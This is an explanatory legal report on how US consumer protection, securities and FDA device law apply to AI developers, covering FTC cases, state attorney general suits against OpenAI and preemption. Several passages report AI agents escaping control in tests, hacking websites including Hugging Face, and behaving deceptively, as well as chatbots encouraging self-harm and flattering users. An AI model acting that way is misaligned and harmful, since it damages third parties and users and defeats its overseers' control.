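For decades the FTC relied on a provision of the FTC Act that mentions only injunctions when it asked federal courts to make companies repay customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision does not authorise such payments. The agency can still obtain refunds if a company has broken one of the FTC's specific trade rules. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company may also agree to pay in a settlement.

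The FTC can generally seek fines only when a company breaks a trade rule or an existing order. In 2024 the maximum was $51,744 per violation, so the total can be large for a product with millions of users. Facebook paid nothing under its 2012 settlement over broken privacy promises, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. FTC orders usually last 20 years, so an order over one model could cover dozens of later ones.

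### False claims about what AI can do

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) describes four of them as unremarkable except for their connection to AI. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested its chatbot against human lawyers, according to Ballard Spahr's *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service, as Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024) reported. The company could keep selling the same chatbot if it stopped comparing the product to a lawyer without evidence.

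In three other cases, sellers promised that AI-powered online shops would earn customers passive income. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*, reports that the FTC shut down FBA Machine and won permanent bans against Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders, whose customers had allegedly lost more than $35 million. The operators had to hand over assets for refunds. The FTC could seek this money despite *AMG* because it also accused the sellers of breaking its trade rule on business opportunities. The FTC has no comparable rule on the safety of AI models.

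The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies was about false marketing, even though the product's failure was dangerous. Evolv sold AI-based scanners to schools, claiming that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In its November 2024 complaint, the agency described a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. When the school made the scanner more sensitive, half of its alarms were false. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. It imposed no fine and did not require Evolv to improve the scanners. This legal theory would not have applied if Evolv had described the scanners accurately, even if they still missed weapons.

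### Rite Aid and untested deployment

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the clearest unfairness case about deploying AI. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It had built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC described a five-day period in which a single image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle.

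In its complaint, the FTC alleged that employees acted on the alerts by searching customers, ordering them out, calling the police and accusing people of past crimes in front of friends and family. False alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Customers could hardly have avoided the injury, since Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

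The FTC faulted Rite Aid for not testing the system's accuracy before using it, or even asking its two vendors whether they had tested it. It also cited the company's failure to track false matches afterwards and its inadequate staff training. So the FTC can treat a failure to test before deployment as part of an unfair practice. But it brought the case years after the system had begun to misidentify people, and it could point to actual injuries, so the case does not establish that skipping a test is unfair when nothing has yet gone wrong.

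The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the company must set up a monitoring programme if it wants to use such systems later. It must also stop using any system whose risks to consumers it cannot control. That condition goes further than the remedies against DoNotPay and Evolv, since Rite Aid cannot satisfy it by changing its advertising. The order legally binds only Rite Aid, but FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya regarded it as a baseline for other companies, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*.

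Rite Aid paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that the 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. The decision is only part of the explanation, because the FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order, and such violations can lead to fines. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy at the time, which may have made a fine seem pointless.

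### Orders to delete models

Rite Aid also had to delete its customers' images and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC had used this remedy in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had deceived Facebook users into giving up personal data, to destroy the algorithms it had derived from that data. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, and Everalbum used some of their photographs to develop technology that it sold to businesses. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the resulting models.

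In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty. The FTC could demand a penalty for a first violation because the company had broken a specific rule on children's privacy.

Model deletion is not a remedy for a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data. Even when the data was obtained unlawfully, no court has tested how far the remedy extends, because Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case and the other companies settled. A judge might well refuse to order the deletion of a model trained on trillions of words if only a small fraction came from deceived users.

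### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

The fifth Operation AI Comply case, against Rytr, raised the question of whether a company breaks the law by supplying a tool that its customers could use to deceive people. This is the issue that matters most for general-purpose models. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for composing customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and get a detailed review with specifics the user had never supplied. Some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

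The FTC voted three to two to accuse Rytr of giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers. It also alleged that Rytr's review-generating feature was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the Commission approved an order banning the company from offering any service for generating reviews.

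Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be liable, since somebody might use their products to write a false advertisement. He warned that punishing a tool for its possible misuse could hinder a promising technology early in its development. Holyoak objected that the majority had not shown a likely injury and had given too little weight to the benefits for honest users.

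Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the Commission withdrew the Rytr order. Under the reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier can still be liable if it supplies marketing material that is itself deceptive, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use its product to break Section 5. The Commission found none of these in the Rytr complaint. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool, and it acknowledged that a customer could use the tool to draft an honest one.

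The dissenters had the better argument on the facts in that complaint, but the comparison with pencils is weak. Rytr's tool could invent details of a holiday the user never took, which a pencil cannot do. Rytr could also see that one account had produced a thousand reviews, while a pencil maker has no record of what people write. If the FTC had shown that Rytr knew where those reviews were going, even the 2025 Commission's reasoning might have supported a case.

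Courts have held a supplier liable on stronger facts. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create and send cheques drawn on any bank account and did little to verify that they controlled it. Fraudsters used the site heavily, and the company later froze accounts that had drawn more than $400 million in cheques. The site also had lawful users, but the company had received many complaints. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had itself engaged in an unfair practice, although its users had committed the fraud.

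*Neovi* would be most useful to the FTC against a developer that hosts its model and kept serving a customer after its own staff had identified him as a scammer. It would be less useful against an open-weight developer, which has no accounts to inspect. The "means and instrumentalities" theory covers only tools used to violate Section 5, through fake reviews or scams for example, so it would not cover a model that helped someone plan a shooting.

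Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before using its unfairness power (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). A later majority on the Commission could return to the theory behind the Rytr order, which no court has ruled on. When the FTC withdrew the order, only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

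### Inquiries into chatbot developers

The FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI by July 2023, when the Washington Post published the agency's 20-page demand for records. The agency asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, a bug that had exposed some users' data, and how OpenAI assessed a model's risks before releasing it. Such a civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena. It can force a developer to reveal what testing it did, but it does not set a standard for the testing. The FTC had filed no public complaint against OpenAI by the end of 2024.

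In September 2025 the FTC began a study of companion chatbots, which can imitate a friend or a romantic partner. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested for harm to children before and after deployment and how they profited from keeping users engaged. The FTC can require answers for such a study without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. These studies can take years. An earlier one on social media and video streaming began in December 2020, and the FTC published the report in September 2024.

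In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, which addresses companies that steer their models' output towards undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal treats developers' marketing as a promise of the best answer the model can give, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the proposal quotes the companies' own words as evidence. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* calls this a significant new theory because it extends deception from claims about a product to how a company designs and optimises a model.

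That theory could affect safety measures as well as politics. Openly refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is not deceptive, but secretly giving a wrong recipe might be if users reasonably expected an accurate answer or a refusal. The developer could reply that no reasonable consumer expects accurate help with a weapon, and it would probably win. The legal risk is greater for less obvious measures, such as giving vaguer answers about biology without telling users, and the simplest protection is to disclose them.

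The proposal is partly aimed at state AI laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) traces it to an executive order that directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws requiring changes to "truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since revised. A policy statement cannot override a state law by itself, and a court would have to decide whether the two conflict.

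A broader investigation became public on September 30, 2026. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency had launched it earlier in the year. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what advanced models can do. Section 5 mostly does not apply to genuine nonprofits, but the FTC can still demand evidence from them. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before the investigation became public. If a signatory broke a specific commitment it had advertised to customers, the FTC could treat the commitment like any other false claim.

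In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. They followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. OpenAI told The Next Web that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On the day the demands went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' consumer laws.

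It makes sense for the FTC to request marketing materials along with incident records, because a company that told customers its test systems were secure might have deceived them if it already knew otherwise. Without such a claim, the agency would have to argue unfairness, and the most obvious victims would be the owners of the hacked websites. The FTC has often treated small businesses as consumers, and *Neovi* protected account holders who had never used the defendant's website. The agency would still have to prove substantial injury, which is difficult if a model broke into a site but did little damage.

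The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The agency can't impose either just by investigating. To force a design change, it would need a settlement or an order that survives the objections the Eleventh Circuit raised in *LabMD*.

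### False claims to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces separate laws against companies that mislead investors. In March 2024 it settled its first cases over false claims about using AI, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' personal data and machine learning to choose investments. According to the SEC, it had no such capability, and it kept making the claim after admitting to examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not produce documents to support this. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

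These were ordinary false marketing cases, like the one against DoNotPay, and nobody alleged that either company's software was dangerous. The SEC has an advantage over the FTC because it can obtain penalties for a first violation. It also measures materiality by what matters to a reasonable investor. Someone buying an AI developer's shares probably cares whether it tests if its chatbot could help with biological weapons, even though someone choosing a chatbot may not, because a disaster or a government ban could destroy the company's value.

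Securities law exposes a developer to more liability once it sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement for a share offering without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A warning about risk can itself mislead. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let investors proceed with claims that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned that security failures might happen when it already knew of one. A developer making a share offering would face the same problem if it warned that its models might escape their test environment but did not disclose that one already had.

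## State attorneys general and consumer protection suits

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws also forbid unfair ones. Many states copied the wording of the FTC Act. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can enforce the law against almost any company that does business with people in the state, wherever the company is based. Like the FTC Act, these laws don't require a developer to test a model or get approval before releasing it. But they usually let a state seek a fine for a first violation, which the FTC can rarely do.

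### The position in 2024

In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI tool for summarising patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals about the tool's safety.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, whenever it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. This duty matters more for safety because it applies however little Pieces advertises. But Texas set no maximum error rate, so Pieces could comply with a much less accurate tool if it described the accuracy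 honestly.

That April, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell had advised companies that the state's consumer protection statute already covered AI. Her examples of deception included untested claims that a system performs as well as a person or that criminals cannot misuse it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, published two similar advisories in January 2025, one of them for health care. The general one warned that a business may be liable for supplying an AI product when it knows, or should know, that others will use it to break the law. The FTC divided over a similar theory in its case about Rytr's review generator. The advisories created no new duties and do not bind courts, but they make it harder for a developer to argue later that it had no notice of how these states interpret their laws.

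### What a state can demand and what it must prove

An attorney general can usually demand documents and testimony before filing a suit. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney) explains that when many states are interested in the same company, one often leads and serves a single subpoena for the group. New York served OpenAI with such a subpoena on June 12, 2026, on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena asked about OpenAI's advertising, its handling of health data, its treatment of minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

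More demands followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's experimental models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fifteen states asked for an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena under its deceptive practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). These powers are limited because a company can answer slowly or incompletely, leaving the state to seek a court order.

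A state suing for deception doesn't have to identify anyone the company hurt. Arizona's statute forbids deception "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged thereby". Adam Raine's parents must prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death, whereas a state can win a deception claim by showing that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead people. Unfairness is harder to prove. In Florida's suit against OpenAI, the test for unfairness is much the same as the FTC Act's, so the state must show substantial injury.

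The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a maximum of $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. If a court counted one violation per user, the maximum would be $20 billion for two million users, or $200 million for only 20,000 children under 13. If it counted every misleading advertisement each user saw, the total could exceed OpenAI's value.

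Courts award much less than this. The statute doesn't say that each user counts as a violation, so a judge could count advertisements, or people proven to have seen them. The $10,000 is also a maximum, and judges consider how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford. Florida's statute lets a court waive the penalty if the company has already repaid the consumers it injured, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

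California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants shows how a court counts violations. In 2020 a judge found about 275,000 misleading communications and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum, totaling $344 million. An appeals court reduced this to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in many conversations with doctors. A state suing OpenAI would have similar trouble with users who never read anything the company published about safety. Penalties normally go to the government, so an injured user would still need a separate claim for compensation.

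### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would adapt its claims to their own statutes. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida also sued Sam Altman, alleging that he personally approved ChatGPT's features and rushed the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review.

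Florida's main deception claim concerns children. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", but the state alleges that the chatbot has encouraged self-harm and made teenagers dependent on it. The quoted sentence is specific enough for a court to test against evidence. Florida also objects to advertisements that promote ChatGPT for managing a farm or a user's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. This claim looks weaker because ChatGPT itself displays a warning about mistakes, but a warning inside a product does not always cure a misleading advertisement.

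The data claim relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires verifiable parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that ChatGPT begins collecting data when someone starts typing, before the person has an account or a parent has seen any terms, and that children can register by entering a false birth date. The state argues that breaking the federal rule is an unfair practice under Florida law, and it expressly disclaims any federal claim.

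That choice was probably tactical, because a federal claim would have let OpenAI move the case to federal court. OpenAI tried to move it anyway, which Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* described as a fight to avoid a state jury. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had sent the case back. The ruling decided only which court will hear the case.

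Florida's consumer statute also does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, the most serious harms in the complaint. The state can answer that it wants penalties for deception, not compensation for deaths. But this exclusion may help explain why only some of the ten counts rely on the statute, while others allege negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. OpenAI could argue that claims over a user's death belong to the user's family. Florida asserts that its attorney general may bring such claims whenever the public interest requires it.

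On September 28, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party. If granted, the order would impose a pre-release duty on OpenAI that no Florida statute imposes. False advertising ordinarily justifies an order to correct the advertisement, so Florida will probably need its unfairness, tort or nuisance claims to justify an order about development. The order would also have to specify what counts as an adequate guardrail, since the FTC's order against LabMD failed for lack of similar specificity.

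OpenAI responded to the June suit in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. It said that, to protect minors, it tries to predict users' ages, gives a more protective version to anyone whose age it is unsure of, and offers tools for parents. These measures may help OpenAI oppose an order covering future conduct, but they are a less complete defense against penalties for statements it made before introducing them.

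### The Meta settlement as a model

In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that it had designed its platforms to keep children hooked while assuring the public that the platforms were safe, and that it had collected young children's data without their parents' consent. In October 2024, a federal judge ruled that Section 230 blocked some of the states' unfairness claims about the platforms' design but let their deception claims go forward. Section 230 is much less likely to block a state's suit over a company's own statements about safety.

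In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved the claims of nearly every state, according to the Associated Press report *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Meta also agreed to add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) credits the states' consumer protection approach with winning $942 million from Meta. The two figures may cover different payments, and only the Associated Press ties its figure to the nationwide settlement.

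The agreement shows that consumer protection suits can change a product's design as well as its advertising, if the company faces enough states and a large enough potential loss. It sets no precedent for chatbot developers, and its new protections bind only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

### The eight suits of October 14, 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. They sued separately to put their cases before local juries, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. OpenAI must therefore defend similar claims in many courts, and a win in Idaho would not bind a judge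 in Kansas.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without adequate grounds. They cite the age ratings of 12 and over or 13 and over that OpenAI chose for its app, and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also allege that the company rushed from one model to the next with too little testing, despite warnings from its staff. Evidence of rushed testing could show that OpenAI's assurances were false, and Arizona separately argues that selling an inadequately tested product is unfair.

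The alleged harms to minors and other users include encouragement of suicide, help with planning violence, dangerous medical advice and reinforcement of delusions. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. The state also calls ChatGPT's humanlike manner and constant agreement "dark patterns" (design tricks that manipulate users) and argues that OpenAI deceived people by not disclosing them. In another count, Arizona alleges that it is an unfair practice for an unlicensed chatbot to give medical, legal and accounting advice.

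Some states also rely on privacy statutes. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI broke a state law on children's and teenagers' data by collecting it for targeted advertising. Montana alleges that the company collected minors' data and users' precise locations without consent. Montana's privacy law also restricts design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of an online service, unless the minor or, for a younger child, a parent consents. To comply, a developer has to get consent or change the feature, and more accurate advertising alone isn't enough. The rule therefore comes closer than deception law to imposing a duty before release.

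A separate Iowa count challenges OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. The count responds to the Hugging Face hack and is unusual in consumer law because OpenAI had not released the models involved. Iowa's consumer fraud statute covers deception and unfair practices "in connection with the lease, sale, or advertisement" of merchandise. An internal experiment does not obviously fit those words, and the hacked company had not bought the experimental model. Iowa could argue that the tests helped OpenAI build products for sale, but a court might find that connection too loose.

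Arizona takes a safer route, alleging that OpenAI hid from consumers that it had failed to secure its test environments. This claim depends on whether customers would have wanted to know about the poor security, and OpenAI could reply that the omission was not material to them.

The states want civil penalties, deletion of data and orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specified safeguards. Iowa also seeks the higher penalties its law allows when a company victimises older people, citing events where OpenAI taught older adults to use AI.

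OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is intended for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers who use it average under 15 minutes a day. That average is little guide to the few teenagers who talk to it for hours, and those are the users whose families have sued. In August the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before that launch, but also that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also said it would prefer rules for the whole industry to rules for one company.

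No ruling on the merits of the Florida suit or the eight October suits had been reported by early December 2026. Zweifel-Keegan observes that the states are relying on the same limited evidence, mostly chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. If the cases survive motions to dismiss, the states can obtain OpenAI's internal test results, which would probably matter more than anything in the complaints.

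### Texas and California follow

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

California's suit of November 16, by contrast, concerns the testing of unreleased models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments under strict control when it had repeatedly lost control of its agents. The state says the company admitted to more than 80 such incidents. The office had served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It now alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than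 public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so it can turn breaches of almost any other law into consumer protection violations, carrying a penalty of up to $2,500 each. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with public rights, such as health or safety, and lets a court order the company to remove the danger. Judges disagree about how far it extends. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid award because it thought nuisance law should not govern the sale of lawful products. California's claim avoids part of that objection because it is based on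 OpenAI's own experiments rather than the sale of a product.

According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI told reporters that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. That the problem is shared would not excuse a false statement by OpenAI about its own safeguards. It could matter to the nuisance claim, where a court may ask what precautions were reasonable, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows that the precautions of an entire industry can be inadequate.

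### British Columbia's suit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Its negligence and product claims are closer to those in the victims' suits than to Florida's consumer claims. The province cannot seek a penalty for each user under tort law, and it must prove causation and its own loss.

British Columbia had considered giving itself a stronger claim. In March 2024 it introduced a bill that would have let it sue companies to recover the public cost of health harms caused by their products, and ministers named social media as a target. It shelved the bill the next month after Meta and other platforms agreed to work with it on online safety. The province already had statutes for tobacco and opioids that let it claim treatment costs for a whole population without proving each patient's case, but it has no equivalent for chatbots.

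### Whether Congress would override these laws

The federal proposals to override state AI laws would mostly spare general consumer protection statutes, though some of the wording is open to dispute. In June 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a version of the moratorium that expressly protected state laws on unfair and deceptive practices and on children's online safety, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A developer could have argued that a $20 billion penalty, or an order to stop building models, was such a burden. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

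The House draft of June 2026 would bar only state laws that target AI development, and Florida's deceptive practices statute is a general law that also covers products such as used cars. But the order Florida wants from the court does target AI development, as OpenAI would surely argue. The result would depend on whether judges looked at the statute or at the order a state sought under it.

How much state law a federal statute overrides depends partly on its wording, as two Supreme Court decisions from 2008 show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for certain medical devices, and the Court held that this also blocked ordinary negligence and product liability suits. In *Altria v. Good*, a federal law restricted state rules on cigarette advertising, but the Court let smokers sue over "light" cigarettes under Maine's deceptive practices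 law because their claims relied on a general duty not to deceive. If Congress overrides state AI law, the states' claims about false safety promises will probably survive more easily than their demands for better testing or a different design.

Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. When California sued a year later, Congress was still considering a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported.

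## Safety rules for medicine, vehicles, lending and hiring

Florida wants a court to forbid OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails, although no Florida statute requires them. Legislatures have already imposed similar duties in a few industries. A company can't lawfully sell software that diagnoses eye disease until the FDA has reviewed it, or run driverless taxis in California without a permit. At the end of 2024, sector rules like these were the strongest pre-release duties that American law applied to AI. Most of them depend on intended use, the purpose a maker gives its product, so they usually don't cover a developer that offers a model for almost any purpose.

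### When software is a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. Software alone can be a device. The FDA infers the maker's intent from evidence such as how the company designs, advertises and sells the product. A disclaimer counts as evidence but does not settle the question, so a company that advertises an app for spotting skin cancer gains little by adding that the app does not give medical advice.

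Riskier devices require more work before release. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually files a premarket notification, called a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. If nothing comparable exists, the maker can request a De Novo classification, in which the FDA decides whether safeguards such as testing requirements can control the device's risks. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

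In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the picture. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified about 87% of patients who had the disease and about 90% of those who did not. The test resembled an AI developer's benchmark, but a government agency decided whether the score was good enough. By the end of 2024 the FDA had authorised about 1,000 devices that used AI, most of them for reading medical images.

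This system handles frequent updates poorly. According to The Regulatory Review, each modification could traditionally require a separate submission. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker can carry out those changes without another submission. This works for retraining a retinal scanner on more photographs, but is much less useful to a company that replaces its whole model every few months.

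Premarket approval gives makers of the highest-risk devices the protection from state-law suits that the Supreme Court recognised in *Riegel*. A device that enters the market through a 510(k) does not get the same protection, because the FDA has checked only that it resembles an older device.

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another covers decision support for health professionals, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart rhythms. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies. It must make recommendations to a professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each one independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The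 last condition is hard for a language model to meet, because the explanation it writes for a recommendation may not reflect how it produced the recommendation.

The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026, mostly in the industry's favour. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of several options. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The wellness guidance is more lenient towards wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, provided they are not sold for managing a disease. Neither exclusion covers software that tells patients what illness they have or how to treat it.

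A general chatbot does this when asked, but it has mostly stayed outside the device rules because its developer does not sell it for that purpose. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT is not designed to substitute for a healthcare provider, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). FDA regulations also exempt makers of general-purpose articles, such as laboratory equipment not promoted for medical use, from registering as device makers.

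OpenAI's position became harder to defend in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a suit over ChatGPT's medical advice, quotes the company as saying that the product exists "to support, not replace, medical care". The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's account, hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about their health every day. Knowing how customers use a product does not prove that the maker intends that use. Building a separate product for health questions is better evidence of intent, though OpenAI could still argue that the purpose is to help people understand their records and prepare for appointments.

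### The same model sold three ways

Suppose a company sells one model as three products with identical weights. A user tells each one that he has slept four hours a night for a month and feels hopeless.

The company advertises the first product as a general assistant for writing, coding and everyday questions. The assistant tells the user that his symptoms resemble depression and suggests treatments. The company did not have to submit anything to the FDA before release, or measure how often such answers are right.

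It advertises the second as a wellness coach that helps people sleep better and handle stress. The lifestyle exclusion covers this product as long as the company advertises it for sleep and stress. If the company's next advertisement says the coach treats insomnia, the coach becomes a medical device, even with no change to its code.

The company advertises the third product as detecting depression from conversation, which makes it a medical device from the start. The company must gather evidence that it works, take it through one of the FDA's review routes, run a quality system and report serious injuries afterwards. If the company skips the review, the government can seek a court order to stop sales or, in serious cases, prosecute, even if every diagnosis is correct.

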